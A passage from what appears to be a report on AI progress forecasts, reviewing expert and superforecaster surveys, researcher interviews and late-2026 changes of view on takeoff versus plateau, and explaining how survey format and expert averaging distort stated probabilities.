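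That is close to this report's definition of takeoff, although it covers all technology, not just AI. It gives no information about a plateau, because someone who rejects the argument may expect anything from a fivefold speed-up to no further progress.

METR (2025) asked a more precise question about acceleration in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

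A takeoff would easily meet this threshold, since ten years' worth of progress in twelve months is faster than six years' worth in two years. These figures are therefore upper limits on the participants' credence in a takeoff before 2029. They are low partly because AI might not be good enough at research by then, so participants also gave forecasts assuming that AI had passed particular tests. If AI beat human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5 and 18 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate more than doubled, while the experts' barely changed. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

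Those last answers come closest to estimating the probability of fast progress given human-level AI. But METR calls the results only suggestive, and there were so few participants that one changed answer could shift a median. The answers also predate the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveys a much larger panel, but mainly about dates. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. These answers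 are compatible with any split of probability between takeoff and plateau.

*My AI Opinions*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, is more explicit than most surveys. It estimates how long after AGI there will be an AI that could bring a century of technological progress in one year, giving a 25 per cent chance of less than 2 years, 50 per cent of less than 10 and 75 per cent of less than 50. The remaining 25 per cent covers both long plateaus and half a century of ordinary growth.

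### What researchers said in interviews

Interviews can supply the reasons that survey percentages leave out. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The questions covered how AI might automate research, what might hold it back, what risks would follow and how governments should respond.

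Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 were somewhat sceptical of explosive growth because of technical constraints, most often a shortage of computing power. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it would require new ideas first. One participant at a company thought the change was already happening and would stay gradual.

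Field and colleagues did not collect probabilities of takeoff in their interviews. They defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth in capabilities, with no minimum speed, so a participant could accept an "explosion" that counts as steady growth under the five-year definitions. The sample leans towards people who take an intelligence explosion seriously, because the interviewers recruited partly from people who had written papers on recursive improvement and partly through an AI safety training programme.

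Participants gave two explanations for the split between companies and universities. Company researchers see unreleased systems and have watched earlier objections fail, but their employers depend on investors and benefit from making large promises. Academics don't have that incentive, but some said colleagues would treat them as cranks for raising the subject. Neither group's view can therefore be treated as neutral.

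### The changes of view in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but by mid-November he expected it by 2030. His main reason in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) is AI's progress in mathematics, from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He also cites METR's assessment of Anthropic. AI is still better at settling well-defined questions than at inventing new theories, but Patel argues that this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because developers mainly want methods that work and care little about theory for its own sake.

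The comparison is good evidence that AI will soon do much of the reasoning in AI research, but weaker evidence of how fast AI would then improve. A computer can check a proof with little computing power, while testing a new training method may take a large share of a company's chips for weeks.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback and had just joined OpenAI's board, put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third if developers do not slow down, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. This forecast depends on both when human-level AI arrives and how quickly superintelligence follows. Superintelligence within a year requires human-level AI within that year, so if human-level AI arrives by then, Christiano's credence in superintelligence before the year ends must be at least about a third. It must be higher if he doubts that human-level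 AI will arrive within the year.

His forecasts of an AI takeover also depend on whether people can control the systems they build, so they are not credences in takeoff. He told Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1, and he opened a lecture in Toronto by warning of a high risk within three years, as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts most abruptly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's timelines had become only slightly shorter in August. At that time Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers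 deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gives METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change.

They read that report as showing that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. One of their new forecasts uses only the simulated histories that match the report, and its median date is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The filtered forecast deserves less trust than the others, because the model gave the reported speed-up such a low probability that its structure may be wrong. If it is, the few runs that match the report are a poor guide to what follows. The group acknowledges that it published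 in a hurry and hasn't worked out why the model was wrong.

### The sceptics' answers

Most of these changes concern dates. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) strongly revised his view on whether AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately revised his view on whether progress will then keep accelerating with fixed computing power.

Davidson reconsiders three stages of the feedback loop. Better AI seems to supply much more research labour than he had thought. Extra labour seems slightly better at producing research progress, since the report is evidence against the most extreme compute bottleneck, though not against one that appears at several times today's pace. Research effort also seems to raise capabilities a little more than he had believed. He concludes that acceleration "could still go either way". This is a near-even judgement based on evidence, but his alternative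 to acceleration is progress that is still much faster than today's, not a plateau.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then had second thoughts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that the report covers the automation of AI research but not whether automated researchers could produce an AI that surpasses experts in every field. That step might need data from outside AI research, which is slow to collect.

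He also doubts that AI labour explains most of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. One published model predicts that if Anthropic increased that computing power at twice the usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

Tadepalli then tests the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers to make such a choice, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team to keep using the latest AI instead of an older model. Both figures fit a rule in which making everyone *s* times as fast is worth as much as having *s*² times as many people. Under that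 rule, a sevenfold speed-up is worth losing 1 − 1/49, or 98 per cent, of researchers, while giving up 40 per cent of a team corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.3. The OpenAI answers are hypothetical choices by people at another company, so they don't establish how much AI helps at Anthropic, but they show how strongly an estimate depends on the wording of the question.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of research task that AI reliably completes in ordinary work at OpenAI and Google with the length extrapolated from benchmark results. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This is a strong reason to distrust forecast dates based on benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about the rate of improvement, because a measure can be 40 times too high and still grow at the right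 speed. However, Naam also finds that from June to October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the forecasts.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz falls between the two camps. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent but not far below, and worries that some people have overreacted.

The philosopher Dan Williams sympathises with the sceptics, but argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the best objections show at most that the enthusiasts are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. So these objections, like those of Narayanan and Kapoor, give almost no support to a plateau.

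### When "50 per cent" means "I don't know"

Treating all these numbers as probabilities assumes that the people who gave them meant them that way. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin questioned this assumption for answers of 50 per cent in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999). When researchers ask people to fill in a blank with a probability, 50 comes up suspiciously often. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that many people write it to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea. Fewer people answered 50 when given an explicit scale from 0 to 100 per cent, which encourages them to think in numbers. In a 2002 follow-up, the pair and two colleagues worked out how to redistribute the surplus 50s and applied the correction to experts' judgements on groundwater pollution.

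Respondents who write 50 per cent because they have no view can badly distort an average. Suppose 80 of 100 respondents give takeoff a 10 per cent chance, and the other 20 have no view and write 50. The mean is 18 per cent, almost double what anyone with an opinion believes, while the median is still 10. If 60 of the 100 had no view, the median would rise to 50, and a journalist could accurately report that the typical respondent gives takeoff an even chance.

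Grace and colleagues offered five answers to their question about an intelligence explosion, the middle one being "about even chance" (41 to 60 per cent). The quarter of respondents who chose it probably include some who had weighed the argument and others who had never thought about it. The published totals can't separate these groups, but a follow-up question could, such as whether a small piece of new evidence would change their answer.

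A survey at Harvard hints at how much format and audience might matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted a question from the 2023 survey about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The AI researchers in 2023 typed in their own numbers, and their median was 5 per cent. The Harvard audience chose from ranges, and before the event its median answer was 40 to 60 per cent. The format is only one possible cause of the difference, because the audience had chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced a great deal between the two surveys.

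### How the list of answers changes the answer

The choice of categories has a better-documented effect. In 1978 Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate how often various causes would be to blame when a car fails to start. One group saw six named causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems", to which they assigned 7.8 per cent. Another group saw the same list with three of the named causes removed. The first group had given those three a total of 39 per cent, so "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8 per cent, but it rose only to 14 per cent.

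Craig Fox and Robert Clemen report five studies of the same tendency in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They asked different people about the same events but divided the possibilities into different categories, and the answers tended towards equal probabilities for the categories each person was given. Fox and Clemen think people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The effect was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but it also appeared among leading decision analysts, whose job includes asking others to estimate probabilities.

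So the problem philosophers found with the principle of indifference, that its answer depends on how the possibilities are divided, also affects people who have never heard of the principle. Someone might have considered credences of 30 per cent for takeoff, 5 per cent for plateau and 65 per cent for everything in between, but state answers halfway between those credences and equal shares. The size of this shift is invented for illustration.

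| Categories in the survey | Stated credence in takeoff | Stated credence in plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff; no takeoff | 40% | not asked |
| Takeoff; in between; plateau | 32% | 19% |
| Takeoff; limited speed-up; steady growth; slowdown; plateau | 25% | 12.5% |
| Takeoff; in between; plateau from lack of chips; plateau from lack of data; other plateau | 25% | 32.5% |

This person believes takeoff is six times as likely as a plateau. In the three surveys that cover both outcomes, their answers make takeoff look about 1.7 times as likely as a plateau in one, twice as likely in another, and less likely in the third. In each survey, the drift makes a plateau look more probable than the person believes. It should do the same for any outcome that people consider improbable, so a survey can show nearly equal weights even when its respondents don't believe the two outcomes are about equally likely.

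In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, with no other option. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), even the slow scenario was very ambitious, so people who expected AI to stall had no scenario that matched their view. The question also asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario. The institute at first presented the answers as probabilities, with a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, but a respondent who is sure that progress will be moderate might still predict that 23 per cent of the panel will call it rapid. The institute revised its wording after critics pointed this out.

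A survey could avoid most of these problems by asking respondents to assume that AI has reached human level, giving them outcomes with specific dates and sizes, including intermediate ones, and varying the list between groups to measure how much the answers shift. No large survey of AI researchers has yet done all of this.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Governments and international bodies usually avoid percentages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, considers it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow or plateau, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Like the OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues, it assigns no probabilities to these paths.

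Calling every scenario plausible sets only a minimum probability for each. If "plausible" means at least a 5 per cent chance, all three of these readers can accept that the OECD's four scenarios are plausible.

| Reader | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 5% | 15% | 45% | 35% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 25% | 5% |

Reader B thinks acceleration is seven times as likely as a stall, while reader C thinks a stall is four times as likely as acceleration. A planner might sensibly prepare for all four paths whichever reader is right. But Fox and Clemen's work suggests that people who see four scenarios with similar headings and lengths will drift towards reader A's probabilities without noticing that they have made a forecast.

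These scenarios also start from present-day AI, so the stall may come before human level. Even a reader with good reasons to give each scenario 25 per cent could not apply those figures to takeoff and plateau.

### What to infer from disagreement

Splitting the difference, which can seem fair when experts disagree this much, gives a result that depends on which opinions they disagree about. For example, one hypothetical expert might expect takeoff while another expects diminishing returns.

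| | Takeoff | In between | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who expects takeoff | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| Expert who expects diminishing returns | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| Simple average | 32.5% | 61% | 6.5% |

The average credence in takeoff is five times that in a plateau. Making the two equal would require giving the first expert only 8 per cent of the weight, which would put both outcomes at about 9 per cent. An even split at 50 per cent each would require half the experts to be certain of takeoff and the other half to be certain of a plateau. In the November 2026 dispute, by contrast, Patel, Christiano and the AI Futures Project argue with people who also expect progress to continue, but more slowly, and hardly anyone on either side predicts that AI will stop improving just above human level.

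Averaging the two experts' probabilities puts takeoff at 32.5 per cent, but taking the geometric mean of their odds puts it at 22 per cent, because that method gives more weight to the second expert's confident rejection of takeoff. Someone who sees no good reason to prefer either method, or to trust one expert more than the other, could keep the whole range from 5 to 60 per cent for takeoff and from 3 to 10 per cent for a plateau. This seems more honest than averaging when the experts have seen the same evidence and still interpret it differently. An average is more useful when each expert knows something the others don't, because it pools their information.

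Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied on METR's report, so treating their forecasts as independent would overstate the evidence from November. If the report is wrong about Anthropic, both forecasts will be wrong too. For someone who has already updated on the report, the forecasts add new evidence only where they rest on something else, such as Patel's argument from mathematics.

Past accuracy might justify trusting some forecasters more than others, but the record is mixed. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Williams notes that it happened in July of that year. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario,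 a figure they later raised to about 75. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, other forecasters' median prediction for 2025 was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue.

All of those forecasts concerned AI below human level. Someone who predicted benchmark scores well may have understood how developers turn money and chips into better models, and that knowledge should help them predict when AI will reach a given level. It is less clear whether it would help them predict what millions of AIs doing research would do next, and nobody has a record of forecasting that.
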